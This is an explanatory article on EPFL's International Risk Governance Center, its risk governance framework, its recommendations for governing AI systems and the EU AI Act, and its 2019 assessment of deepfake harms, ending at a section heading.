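# EPFL's International Risk Governance Center on AI and Deepfake Risks

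## What was the International Risk Governance Center, and how did it work?

The International Risk Governance Center was a policy-advice unit at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne. Its staff brought researchers, officials and companies together to discuss technologies whose dangers nobody yet understood well, and published reports on the results. The subjects ranged from shale gas to space debris. Between 2018 and 2022 they included artificial intelligence, in particular decision-making algorithms and deepfakes, which are images, video, audio or text fabricated or manipulated with machine learning. The center closed on 31 July 2023.

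### Council and Center

Two bodies used the initials IRGC. The International Risk Governance Council was a non-profit foundation that began work in Geneva in 2003 with the Swiss government's help. The International Risk Governance Center was the EPFL unit that later carried on the foundation's work. The fullest history, *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025), traces the foundation to informal talks among business, government and academic leaders at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland. Granger Morgan, of Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the foundation's scientific council, and Marie-Valentine Florin ran its secretariat, so their paper is more reliable on dates and funding than on how good the foundation's work was.

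Until 2012, the foundation's money came from the Swiss state secretariat for education and research, the Swiss development agency, the reinsurer Swiss Re, the power companies EDF, E.ON and ATEL, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman. Austria, the United States, China and South Korea gave money or in-kind support. The state secretariat reviewed the value of the foundation's work and proposed that one of the federal technical universities or research institutes take it in. EPFL offered to create a center, and the staff moved from Geneva to the Lausanne campus in June 2012. EPFL paid most of the costs from then on.

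Sources differ on when the Center took over. Morgan and colleagues give 2012, but according to the web page that collects IRGC's *Annual Reports*, the Center organised activities only from 2016. The dates may both be right, because the office seems to have moved before the name on the publications changed. A 2015 report from Lausanne still lists the Council as its publisher, and by 2017 the Center held the copyright. The foundation continued to exist alongside the Center throughout.

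In April 2023 Florin wrote in IRGC's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) that the Center would close in July and that its staff were working to transfer activities back to the foundation. According to Morgan and colleagues, IRGC's leaders explored a merger with several other Swiss bodies, found no viable way to continue, and gave the remaining assets to the Laboratory for Energy Systems Analysis at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a federal research institute. They attribute this to a lack of funding. IRGC struggled to raise money beyond what EPFL supplied, they write, because it was an academic institution that acted as a think tank and because it wrote for a broad international audience. The laboratory is using the remaining funds to study risks in the energy transition, and it keeps the publications open to the public. EPFL has archived the Center's website, with a notice directing readers to the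 foundation's site.

### Risk governance and risk management

IRGC uses "risk management" to mean designing and carrying out measures to avoid, reduce, transfer or retain a risk. Risk governance is broader. In *Forged Authenticity*, the center's policy brief on deepfakes, Collins (2019) defined governance as all the actors, rules, traditions and institutions through which people make authoritative decisions, and warned against equating it with government or regulation. Risk governance therefore includes the earlier questions of who gets to define the problem, whose information counts and which rules already apply.

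The distinction matters most when no single organization controls the risk. A factory manager can reduce the chance of a chemical leak because one firm owns the valves, employs the staff and bears the legal duty. A fabricated video may involve a programmer in one country, a website in another and a victim in a third, so no single manager can act on all of them.

These rules may be hard law or soft law. Hard law consists of binding rules that a state enforces. Soft law covers industry codes of practice, technical standards and the terms of service that users accept when they join a platform. Collins noted that soft law is typically international in scope and easier to modify, but that its transparency and accountability are limited and governments do not enforce it directly.

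### The Risk Governance Framework

A team led by Ortwin Renn of the University of Stuttgart set out IRGC's general procedure for handling a risk in a 2005 white paper. IRGC (2017) is a shorter, revised introduction to the procedure that also applies it to automated cars. The procedure has four stages, each of which includes communication, stakeholder involvement and attention to social context.

Pre-assessment comes before any measurement. Participants define the risk, whom it affects, how far ahead to look and which laws already cover it. They also look for early warnings. For automated cars, IRGC began with questions an engineer might skip, such as why some parties want these cars and whether anyone opposes them. Mistakes at this stage affect later work. For example, a team that wrongly frames a problem as local will not collect evidence about its spread.

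Appraisal then gathers two kinds of knowledge. A risk assessment measures the hazard, how far people or assets are exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how likely and severe the harm would be. A concern assessment covers what different groups believe, value and fear about the same risk, and whether they might mobilise against a decision. IRGC regarded the concern assessment as a key feature of its approach, and insisted that social scientists carry it out as rigorously as toxicologists or engineers do their own work. Its example was the North Sea herring fishery, which collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored early warnings. When stocks fell dangerously low again in 1995, the authorities combined the biological evidence with an assessment of what fishermen and the industry stood to lose, and involved them in the decision on quotas. By 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure.

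In characterisation and evaluation, analysts use that knowledge to judge the risk. They first ask what kind of ignorance they face, because the answer determines the strategy and who takes part.

| State of knowledge | Meaning | Strategy | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Causes and remedies are well known, as with seat belts | Routine regulation | Regulators and industry experts |
| Complex | Causes are hard to identify and quantify, as in power grids | Expert modelling and robust safeguards | The same, plus outside scientists |
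| Uncertain | Data are missing or unclear, as with newly engineered organisms | Precaution and resilience | The same, plus affected stakeholders |
| Ambiguous | People disagree about what the evidence means or what matters, as with genetically modified crops | Discussion aimed at mutual understanding | The same, plus civil society |

Most real risks mix these. The evaluation has three possible results. An acceptable risk needs no further reduction, a tolerable one is worth taking for its benefits if someone reduces it, and an intolerable one must be avoided. For automated cars, the question is when they will be safe enough for public roads, and IRGC said that statistics alone cannot answer it.

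In the management stage, decision-makers generate options, compare them on criteria such as effectiveness and cost, choose, implement, monitor the results and return to the assessment if conditions change. IRGC favoured what it called planned adaptive regulation, in which the regulator schedules a review from the start and pays for the research that will inform it. It wanted different people to appraise and manage a risk, so that neither task would be adjusted to suit the other, but both groups were to share the work of framing and evaluation.

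Communication in this scheme has to run in both directions from the beginning, so explaining a finished decision to the public does not count. IRGC's cautionary example was the Italian town of L'Aquila, where scientists met six days before the 2009 earthquake and told officials how uncertain the evidence was. The officials then told residents to stay calm. IRGC also listed "paralysis by analysis" among the failures that an over-inclusive process can produce. The table does not remove a circularity in deciding whom to involve. Whoever decides that a risk is merely complex also decides that affected people need not attend, even though those people might have pointed out that it was ambiguous.

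Criticism of the framework appeared early, some of it under IRGC's own name. In a 2008 volume edited by Renn and Walker, outside experts on risk governance published critiques, and Renn listed the lessons in a closing discussion. In 2012, Andreas Klinke and Renn substantively revised the model to add a dynamic, adaptive component and to capture the iterative character of risk governance. Their revision amounts to a criticism of the 2005 version, whose orderly stages suit a risk that does not change. In 2017, IRGC described the revision in an appendix but kept the original concepts, and instead responded to requests for clearer and simpler wording.

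Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that some people saw IRGC as slowing technological innovation, particularly in AI governance, where some technical experts thought regulation was holding the field back. They reply that IRGC always meant to explore, anticipate and prepare before it was too late to act. This explains IRGC's purpose but leaves open whether early caution does more good than harm, which depends on the technology.

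### What the 2015 guidelines added

The framework assumes that there is something to appraise, but with an emerging risk there may be very little. IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) uses the term for both new risks and familiar risks that become apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions. One of IRGC's examples of a familiar risk in new conditions was malaria moving into northern regions. Emerging risks can arise because a product is too new for anyone to know its effects, because systems have become so interconnected that a small failure spreads, or because circumstances have changed around an established technology.

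Ordinary forecasting fails here because even the most probable future will probably not happen, including when every probability is known. If a forecaster must predict five successive developments and has a 0.8 chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. IRGC instead recommended planning for several futures. An organisation first makes sense of the present and looks for weak signals of change, then develops scenarios, generates options and a strategy, implements the strategy, and reviews both the risk and its own decisions.

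Under IRGC's guidelines, an organisation could act on the factors that feed the risk, take precautions, reduce its own vulnerability, change how much risk it was willing to bear, use conventional tools if the risk proved familiar, or do nothing. The aim was to reach the point where the risk could come off the watch list because it had either faded or become routine. IRGC also wanted a "conductor" to coordinate everyone, inside and outside the organisation, who helped assess, manage and communicate the risk. The guidelines fit a company or a ministry well but fit a society-wide problem less well, because nobody has the authority to appoint one person to coordinate the response across the internet.

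### From workshop to report: the deepfake meeting of 2019

The center usually brought together a mixed group of researchers and practitioners, held a structured discussion, and wrote up the result. Computing became one of its main subjects partly through James Larus, the dean of computer and communication sciences at EPFL. He admitted in IRGC's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) that he had shifted some of its focus towards computer security and artificial intelligence.

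The deepfake brief is an example of how the center worked. The center held a workshop each year at Swiss Re's conference center near Zurich, and the one on 9 and 10 September 2019 was about deepfakes. The Swiss Re Institute, the reinsurer's research arm, co-organised the meeting and helped pay for it. Participants tried to clarify the issues and sketch possible responses. They listed harms, from ruined reputations to machine-written student papers, and worked through a hypothetical case in which claimants send an insurer fabricated photographs. The 27 participants Collins named are grouped by employer below.

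| Sector | Number | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 10 | EPFL (3), ETH Zurich, Idiap, Tsinghua, John Jay College, Arizona State, Fraunhofer ISI, Centre for Research and Technology Hellas |
| Insurance | 7 | Swiss Re (5), Zurich Insurance (2) |
| Technology companies | 3 | NVIDIA (2), IBM |
| Public bodies and policy initiatives | 3 | European Parliament Research Service, Hybrid COE, Joint European Disruptive Initiative |
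| News and broadcasting | 2 | Agence France-Presse, European Broadcasting Union |
| Banking | 1 | BNP Paribas |
| Law firm | 1 | DAC Beachcroft |

More than a quarter of the workshop participants worked for insurers, and Swiss Re sent more people than any other employer. The participant list includes no social media company, so when someone suggested slowing down all sharing across internet platforms, nobody who ran such a platform was there to explain what that would involve. The list also includes no organisation that supports victims of sexual deepfakes, although pornography made up nearly all the deepfake videos then counted online. IRGC's own table calls for affected people and civil society to take part when a risk is ambiguous. The workshop looks more like what the table describes for a complex risk, where experts supply the knowledge.

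Twenty people commented on the brief while it was being prepared, eleven of whom had taken part in the meeting. The other nine included Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project, Jeremy West of the OECD, two more people from Swiss Re and one from EPFL. As at the meeting, no platform company was represented. The brief was prepared quickly. It is dated 2019, and its references include an item dated 9 December, three months after the meeting.

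Aengus Collins, the center's deputy director, wrote the deepfakes brief, with contributions from Florin and Anshuman Saxena. In 2010 the IRGC foundation's board had been uncomfortable about issuing an official report on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and it began publishing controversial work under its authors' names. The center named an author for the deepfakes brief too, but still took full responsibility for the content. It stated that the views were not necessarily those of the workshop participants or their employers. Collins described the brief as both summarising the proceedings and elaborating on them, so readers cannot tell which proposals the group discussed and which he added afterwards, except where he credits the workshop. The brief's fifteen responses are best read as the center's own, informed by two days of expert conversation.

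### Publications on AI

The center's main publications on artificial intelligence, with one earlier paper on a neighbouring subject, were:

- 2016: *Risk and Opportunities Governance of Autonomous Cars*, a background paper for a workshop in Zurich.
- 2018: *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms*, a workshop report on systems that learn from data and then recommend or make decisions.
- 2019: *Forged Authenticity: Governing Deepfake Risks*, the policy brief by Collins.
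- 2020: *Governance of and by Digital Technology*, the proceedings of a conference.
- 2022: *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems*, a short article that concluded the center's work for TRIGGER, an EU-funded research project on Europe's role in global governance.

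## What did the center recommend for AI systems in general?

The center published two main documents on AI in general. After a workshop in July 2018, it analysed how decision-making algorithms go wrong, and in February 2022 it made nine recommendations, most addressed to the European Union. The later advice builds on the earlier analysis, especially in preferring to regulate AI separately in each field of use.

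### Why algorithms that learn?

At the workshop on 9 and 10 July 2018, 30 people from data science, regulation, policy analysis, industry and insurance discussed decision-making algorithms of every kind. IRGC's subsequent report, *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* (2018), focused on algorithms that learn from data, which the center called decision-making learning algorithms (DMLAs).

An engineer who writes a conventional program chooses its rules and can read them afterwards, but a learning system's rules emerge from its data and training method. A bank's conventional program might reject loan applicants below an income that a programmer picked, whereas a learning system would derive its criteria from past loans and might revise them as new loans came in. Such systems can therefore take over tasks that once needed trained people, but their behaviour is hard to predict, and IRGC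 admitted that nobody quite knew how to test them. Testing is easier when developers release a system in fixed versions, because they can check each version before release, while a system that keeps learning in use may change after the check.

In 2018 few organisations beyond the largest technology companies and certain governments used learning systems, so IRGC had little experience of actual harm to draw on. It held that the risks vary with four things:

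- the method and data, including where the system learns and with what human guidance
- the degree of human control over its decisions
- the domain, such as medicine or policing, with its existing rules and standards
- the purpose of the system and the people behind it, including who gains and who loses

### Errors and bias

A learning system can find a real pattern and still mislead the people who use it. IRGC gave the example of a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. It may learn that patients with asthma are more likely to survive, which is true in the records, but only because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the prediction would withdraw the extra care that had kept them alive. Records can also have gaps. A model that predicts who will commit a crime on bail learns nothing about people who were denied bail, because nobody knows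 what they would have done.

Even with a very low error rate, a system that screens a large population can flag many innocent people. IRGC cited SKYNET, a proposed US National Security Agency system for finding terrorist couriers through smartphone data. Its false-alarm rate was 0.008%, so screening about 55 million people would flag about 4,400 innocent ones (55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400).

The probability that a flagged person is guilty depends on the number of real couriers, which IRGC did not estimate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of the 55 million people are couriers and the system finds half of them. It then flags 50 couriers and 4,400 innocent people, so about 1.1% of those flagged are guilty. With 1,000 couriers the share would be about 10%, and it would reach half only with about 8,800. Analysts might use such a list to decide where to look next, since it narrows 55 million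 people to a few thousand, but they could not justify arresting people based on it.

Removing race or income from the data does not prevent discrimination, because other information can act as a proxy. Staples, an American office-supplies retailer, offered online discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's shop. Low-income customers tended to live further away, so they paid more, although the pricing rule depended only on distance. Detecting this effect requires comparing prices with incomes, so a company that wants to check for bias may need the sensitive data it excluded in order to be fair. Deleting the proxy is not always a good alternative, because a postal code may also contain useful information, such as the risk of flooding.

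IRGC left open whether society would accept such checks and whether the law would have to change. An EU amendment of July 2026 has since extended the legal basis for processing personal data in certain kinds of bias detection, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes more checks lawful, but the people whose data is processed must still trust the company not to leak it or use it for something else.

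IRGC also saw a trade-off between performance and explanation. It thought developers should give up some performance to make a system's decisions easier to explain if those decisions do people serious harm. It warned that an operator might get around the requirement by constructing a plausible explanation afterwards. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. A company may fall outside that rule if it adds a person at the end of the process, so it matters whether that person really makes the decision.

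### Humans in, on and off the loop

IRGC distinguished three degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, the algorithm stops at some stage and waits for a person to decide. With a human on the loop, the algorithm carries on by itself but informs a supervisor who can step in. With humans off the loop, nobody can take control, either because the designers didn't provide for supervision or because the decision is irreversible, as with launching nuclear missiles.

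IRGC warned that a human "on the loop", who only supervises the system, is often off the loop in practice. One reason is volume and speed. A trading algorithm can place complex orders worth millions in a fraction of a second, and no supervisor can review them in time. Another is that a person who only watches may lack the context, practice or attention to take over at a critical moment.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle at night. According to the American accident investigators' preliminary findings, which IRGC quoted, the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and determined only 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. Uber did not allow emergency braking under computer control, because it wanted to reduce erratic behaviour. It relied on the operator to intervene, but the system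 could not alert the operator. The operator nominally supervised the car but had almost no chance of acting on what the software had detected. A regulator therefore learns little from a company's statement that a human supervises its system. More useful evidence would be how many decisions the supervisor sees, how much time there is to respond to each one, and how often the supervisor has overruled the machine.

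Two years before the accident, the center had considered how safe an automated car should be before it goes on the road. Morgan and colleagues recount that, after a London conference on adaptive regulation in January 2016, IRGC suggested regulators might allow the cars once they were somewhat safer than human drivers. Regulators might arguably allow them even earlier, because manufacturers would learn faster from imperfect cars in use and so reduce deaths sooner. A workshop in Zurich that June favoured exceptions to existing rules over new laws until there was more experience. The argument for allowing the cars early is strong if manufacturers do learn quickly, but the early risks fall on other road users who never agreed to take part, while the benefits come later and go to everyone.

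### Domain, purpose and responsibility

The debate over self-driving cars uses the human driver as its benchmark, and IRGC wanted a comparable benchmark in each field. It might be the reliability of current avionics for an aircraft system, or due process for a criminal court. Such a comparison is fairer than demanding perfection, because human decision-makers are also biased and inconsistent. But counting errors is not enough, since IRGC noted that a learning system may make fewer but worse mistakes than a person. It also supposed that people would more readily forgive a human for an obvious error. In new fields with no benchmark, those involved would have to agree on one.

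An accurate system can still have an unacceptable purpose. IRGC gave the example of China's experiments in scoring citizens. A government can use the same linked data both to improve public services and to control behaviour, and better data would make that control more effective.

Responsibility for a decision is difficult to assign because so many parties contribute to it, from data brokers and programmers to owners and users. IRGC foresaw that regulators might take a shortcut by placing liability mainly on insurers, who are experts at spreading risk. The British government had done something similar for automated cars, where the insurer pays first and may then claim from others at fault. This is simpler for victims than proving which piece of code failed. The insurer can limit its liability if the user altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update.

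IRGC preferred governing learning algorithms with rules that adapt to experience, and saw no need to settle the matter in a single decision, such as a moratorium. But where damage might be irreversible, it said people must be able to stop the process.

### The TRIGGER project and the 2020 conference

The center turned this analysis into advice for the EU through TRIGGER, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022 and was led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The partners studied how much influence the EU has on world affairs and how it could gain more. The center led the research on technology, according to IRGC's *Digital technology and EU governance (2019-2022)*. A working paper of May 2020 examined AI in vehicles, public administration and healthcare. According to IRGC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), the paper suggested that the EU might have most influence on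 world rules in fields where ethical principles are especially prominent.

On 18 November 2020 the center and TRIGGER held an online conference that drew nearly 150 people. The briefing, IRGC's *Governance Of and By Digital Technology* (2020), distinguishes governance of technology, which means making rules to prevent harm, from governance by technology, which means using algorithms to govern. The danger of the second is that people and institutions lose the ability to decide for themselves. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School gave the keynotes. Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham argued that the EU's approach at the time should not be called "risk-based". Bryan Ford of EPFL gave a talk titled "When and why Machine Learning should never, ever be used in governance".

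Collins wrote the first version of the nine recommendations for a TRIGGER report in 2021. They then concerned EU governance of digital technologies as a whole, which is why some of them have little to do with AI in particular. Florin (2022) summarized them in *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems*, published on 28 February. She stated that the views were not a consensus judgement of IRGC or of her three reviewers. All three had ties to the center, Larus as its academic director and Elettra Ronchi and Michael Veale as speakers at the conference.

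### The nine recommendations

Three of the recommendations concern which systems to restrict. Governments should prioritize algorithmic decision-making, and treat a system as high-risk if it decides critical matters for citizens or consumers without appropriate human oversight. Florin included systems that look harmless, such as hospital scheduling software that fails to recognise an urgent case. Governments should also consider precaution for some uses of AI, which she took to mean requiring measures against harm until there is enough evidence that the technology will not cause severe harm, or until techniques exist to prevent it. She argued that digital technologies can spread faster than researchers can study them, and that precaution would encourage companies to develop better privacy and anti-discrimination techniques. But companies might instead leave the market, and Florin gave no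 example of precaution leading to better techniques. Finally, the EU should define ethical red lines, which rule out some uses whatever their benefits.

Three more recommendations concern the form of the rules. The EU should be clearer about how it combines regulation by principle, such as fairness, with regulation by risk, which requires evidence of harm. Developers need principles that they can put into code and auditors can check. Florin cited the Veritas Consortium as a model, an industry group that wrote methods for assessing fairness in credit scoring, marketing and insurance. Policymakers should focus on regulation by domain, because benefits and risks arise in particular uses. They should also balance public and private governance. The GDPR had spread European rules abroad, but Florin warned against concluding that a flagship law always works best. Sector standards or codes of conduct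 may sometimes give Europe more leverage, although they are harder to enforce.

For technology, the center recommended investing in tools for privacy and trustworthiness, including confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. Such tools might ease the bias dilemma of 2018 by letting an auditor test a system without seeing anyone's personal record. Florin also raised the possibility of building legal rules into mandatory technical specifications, but acknowledged doubts about whether that would be legitimate.

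The remaining two recommendations concern Europe's place in the world. The EU should clarify what it means by digital sovereignty, including the costs, and develop a strategy for working with other powers, chiefly the United States and China. Florin expected all three to agree on very little, but the EU and the United States to agree on much more.

The center's recommendations vary in how much they require. A legislator could adopt a rule that treats unsupervised decisions on critical matters as high-risk. The advice to clarify sovereignty and to balance public and private governance is less demanding, because a government could say it had followed it after publishing a strategy paper.

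### Exceptions and red lines

Florin's advice on high-risk systems includes an exception that seems to conflict with her red lines. If the approach would ban a use that could cause unacceptable risks but also bring high benefits, she wanted governments to decide case by case. Her red lines, however, rule out some uses regardless of benefit. Fixing a short list of absolute bans first and weighing everything else could reconcile the two, but she called the risks "unacceptable" in both places, so the exception seems to cover the same systems that the red lines exclude. She called for a transparent and legitimate process to draw the lines but didn't say who would run it or who would grant the exceptions.

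If high benefits can override a ban, every developer has a reason to promise them, and regulators have to judge those promises before anyone has used the system. An absolute ban avoids this problem but may block something valuable that nobody foresaw. The center's 2018 remark about irreversible damage partly helps identify which bans should be absolute. It would justify an absolute ban on weapons that decide whom to kill, Florin's example of a possible red line, but it would not explain a ban on social scoring, where the objection concerns rights more than irreversibility.

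EU legislators faced a similar conflict over facial recognition in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and wrote exceptions into the ban. Article 5 of the Act, adopted in 2024, forbids police to identify people remotely in real time in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding missing persons. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons built only for military use, because Article 2 excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

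### Domains and general-purpose models

The center's most consistent advice on AI was to regulate it by domain. This works well for a system with one job. A medical regulator can compare a diagnostic program with existing diagnostic standards without having to understand lending or policing. But a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, has no single domain. The same model may summarise a patient's notes at a hospital and sort job applications for an employer. Its developer may not know about either use, and the hospital and the employer cannot easily inspect how the developer trained it. A flaw in the model can appear in many domains at once, and each regulator sees only the effects in its own domain.

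IRGC had recognised in 2018 that machine learning was a general-purpose technology, and took this as a reason to differentiate between uses. That was reasonable while developers mostly built a separate system for each task. Florin's article appeared nine months before ChatGPT and commented on the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which also had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament added one later. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

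The center did not revise its position before it closed. In an overview of its digital work, IRGC listed generative AI as a possible future topic and described the task as limiting the technology to applications and users that would not harm society, which is still regulation by use. The Act keeps that approach for high-risk systems but adds duties for the companies that supply the underlying models, so the domain rules have proved necessary but insufficient.

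### The AI Act in late 2026

The Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. The Act bans practices with unacceptable risk, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, and subjects limited-risk systems mainly to transparency rules, including those for deepfakes. The first two categories fairly closely match Florin's red lines and the priority she gave to algorithmic decision-making. The proposal was already public when she wrote, and she cited it with approval, so the match is not evidence of her influence.

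The high-risk duties are not yet in force for most systems. The National Law Review reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which are those in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade federation. The amendment also banned more practices and, as Orrick notes, expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose models.

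By Florin's standard of precaution, the delay is a step backwards. An employer can keep using an algorithm to select applicants for another sixteen months before the Act's high-risk duties apply, although data protection and other existing laws still bind it. Raposo (2026) objects to the amendment for the opposite reason in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes largely cosmetic, giving Brussels only more time. Both criticisms can be right, since postponing a duty protects no one in the meantime and doesn't make the duty easier to meet later. Florin predicted in 2022 that the AI rules would perhaps be even harder to implement than the GDPR.

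## How did the center assess the risks of deepfakes?

The center generally advised judging AI by its uses, and it had already done so for deepfakes in 2019. In *Forged Authenticity*, Collins sorted the possible harms, proposed three tests for ranking them, and concluded that harm to individuals and to society deserved attention before harm to most organisations.

### Definition and technology

Collins defined a deepfake as any digital content, from text to video, that someone fabricated or manipulated with machine learning, even without intent to deceive. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025), a review of published definitions, lists many narrower ones that cover only video or only deceptive content. The broad definition let Collins consider cloned voices and machine-written student papers together with face-swapped films. It also includes parodies, which were the most widely circulated deepfakes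 when Collins wrote. This breadth has become a greater weakness since 2019 because chatbots now write much ordinary text, such as routine business letters, which the definition covers if read literally.

Collins named four technological factors behind deepfakes: algorithms, computing power, training data and internet platforms. The main algorithm at the time was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which pits two models against each other. A generator produces fake samples, such as faces, and a discriminator classifies each sample as fake or as coming from the original data. Both models learn from the result. Training ideally ends when the fakes are so good that the discriminator does no better than chance.

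Many image generators now use diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They can then start from random noise and refine it step by step into an image that fits a written description. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the makers of sexual deepfakes rely on high-quality models of this general kind, including Flux, which anyone can download and easily adapt to depict a particular person.

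Collins showed how cheap computing had become by comparing two ways to train a standard image classifier. A machine that could do it in a few hours would cost about $120,000 to buy, while rented cloud computers could do it in eight minutes for less than $50. Fakes also required less data. Their makers once needed many pictures of a target, which is one reason they chose public figures, but in 2019 researchers produced talking-head videos from only a handful of images, which made it possible to target private people too.

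Platforms matter because they spread fakes quickly. Their business models reward rapid sharing, and they do not have the same responsibilities as broadcasters for what they carry. But some fakes can do harm without a platform, such as a fabricated photograph that a fraudster sends straight to an insurer.

### Kinds of harm

Collins classified harms by their impact and by whom they affect. His examples for individuals and organisations were:

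| Level | Reputational damage | Financial damage | Manipulation of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Intimidation, abuse, defamation | Identity theft, phishing-type scams, extortion | Attacks on politicians |
| Organisational | Damage to a brand, loss of trust in the organisation | Stock-price manipulation, insurance fraud | Fabricated court evidence, media manipulation, faked student papers, attacks on parties and advocacy groups |

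The risks he listed for society as a whole were damage to cohesion and to norms of trust and truth, manipulation of elections from inside or outside the country, and the deliberate provocation of tension, panic or conflict. The categories overlap; for example, a blackmailer may threaten someone's reputation to get money.

The table lists possible harms, whether or not anyone had observed them. Collins knew of no court case, for example, in which anyone had shown that evidence was a deepfake. Most documented cases were pornographic. He cited a 2019 count by Ajder and colleagues, who found 14,678 deepfake videos on the internet, 96% of them pornographic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still repeats that percentage, although it describes the internet of 2019. The count also leaves out cloned voices on the telephone and images sent privately, so it can't show how much of all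 deepfake harm comes from pornography and how much from fraud.

### The liar's dividend

Because people know that convincing deepfakes exist, a dishonest person who has never made one can dismiss an authentic recording as fabricated. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend, and Collins adopted the term. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies it to the International Criminal Court. A commander heard giving an unlawful order on a recording may claim that someone cloned his voice. He can benefit even if the judges eventually reject the claim, for example if the prosecution has to spend months proving that the recording is genuine.

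The size of the dividend depends on how common people believe fakes to be, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats as a problem in probability. Suppose a viewer believes that a share *p* of recordings of a certain kind are fake. A detector catches a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine recordings. In the simplest case, where no recording carries a digital signature, Bayes's rule gives the probability that a recording which passes the detector is genuine:

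P(genuine | passed) = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)]

The liar's dividend is one minus this probability, so it depends on how common the viewer thinks fakes are as well as on the detector's accuracy. For a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, the dividend is about 2% if the viewer thinks one recording in ten is fake, and about 17% if the viewer thinks half are.

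This helps explain Collins's claim that some of the most corrosive effects on society would probably be unintended. Scammers, pornographers and satirists acting independently can together persuade the public that fakes are everywhere, which makes liars more believable when they dismiss real evidence as fake. Prosecuting the malicious ones would solve only part of the problem, and warnings about deepfakes, including the center's own, may add to it.

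### Severity, scale and resilience

Collins proposed prioritizing deepfakes by severity (the level of harm), scale (how widespread the harm is) and resilience (how well the target can withstand it). The following three cases show how these criteria work.

Suppose someone puts a private person's face into a pornographic video and uploads it. The harm is severe and may last for years because copies stay online. Each video has one main victim, so the scale of the harm looks small. Resilience is low because many people lack the money or psychological support to recover.

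The workshop discussed a case in which a claimant sends an insurer fabricated images. One false payment does little harm to a large company. Collins expected that if the practice spread, insurers would adjust their already sophisticated processes for catching fraud by buying detection software or investigating more claims. Their profit margins might fall, but no company would be at a competitive disadvantage unless it received far more fakes than the others.

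The risk from a slow loss of trust in recordings is almost the opposite of the risk from sexual deepfakes. Few people suffer much direct harm from any one fake, but the effect could reach everyone who relies on recordings. Collins thought resilience would vary between countries and saw no simple policy that could restore trust once it had eroded. People might also never respond to the damage, since nobody suffers a sudden loss.

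He concluded that there was an initial case for putting individuals and society first, and that many organisations, particularly companies, had the resources to absorb the harm. He made an exception for institutions that society depends on. If criminals widely doctored evidence, for instance, the damage would extend well beyond the courts.

The argument about insurers is a convincing reason to think they would survive, but a company can absorb a cost by passing it on to its customers. If insurers investigate more claims, honest customers wait longer for their money, and if margins fall, premiums may rise. The delays and higher premiums fall on individuals, who are less able to bear them.

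The tests have no scores or weights, so two assessors could agree on all the facts and still rank the cases differently. The scores below are hypothetical and run from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst.

| Case | Severity | Scale | Lack of resilience | Total | Total if scale counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of a private person | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Faked insurance claim | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
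| Slow loss of trust in recordings | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 16 |

The sexual deepfake ranks first if all criteria have equal weight, but counting scale twice would put the loss of trust first. The insurance claim ranks last either way, which fits Collins's conclusion, though he did not rank harm to individuals against harm to society.

It is also unclear whether "scale" should measure the reach of one video or of a whole category. One sexual deepfake might score 2, while sexual deepfakes as a category might score 4, which would rank them first under both weightings (with totals of 14 and 18). The higher score seems closer to what Collins intended, because he meant the tests for categories of deepfake, although his example for the individual level was a single victim.

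### Comparison with IRGC's framework

Collins did not formally apply IRGC's own Risk Governance Framework. His table partly serves as a pre-assessment, and his resilience test resembles the measurement of vulnerability in a risk assessment. But the framework also requires an estimate of how likely the harm is, which none of the three tests includes. Collins did not do a concern assessment, classify each risk by the state of knowledge about it, or judge which risks were acceptable. He mentioned the center's earlier guidelines on emerging and systemic risks only in his conclusion, as possible parts of a wider approach to new technologies.

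Leaving out likelihood means that a frightening but rare harm can rank as high as a common one. The omission was defensible in 2019, when there were few records of deepfake incidents to estimate likelihood from. Collins described the exercise as triage and asked for more detailed studies of each field. In *Risk governance and the rise of deepfakes*, Collins and Ebrahimi (2021) kept the same table and tests but warned against overstating the risks, because many of the harms were still only possibilities and most people lacked the skills and resources to make high-quality fakes.

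### Sexual deepfakes

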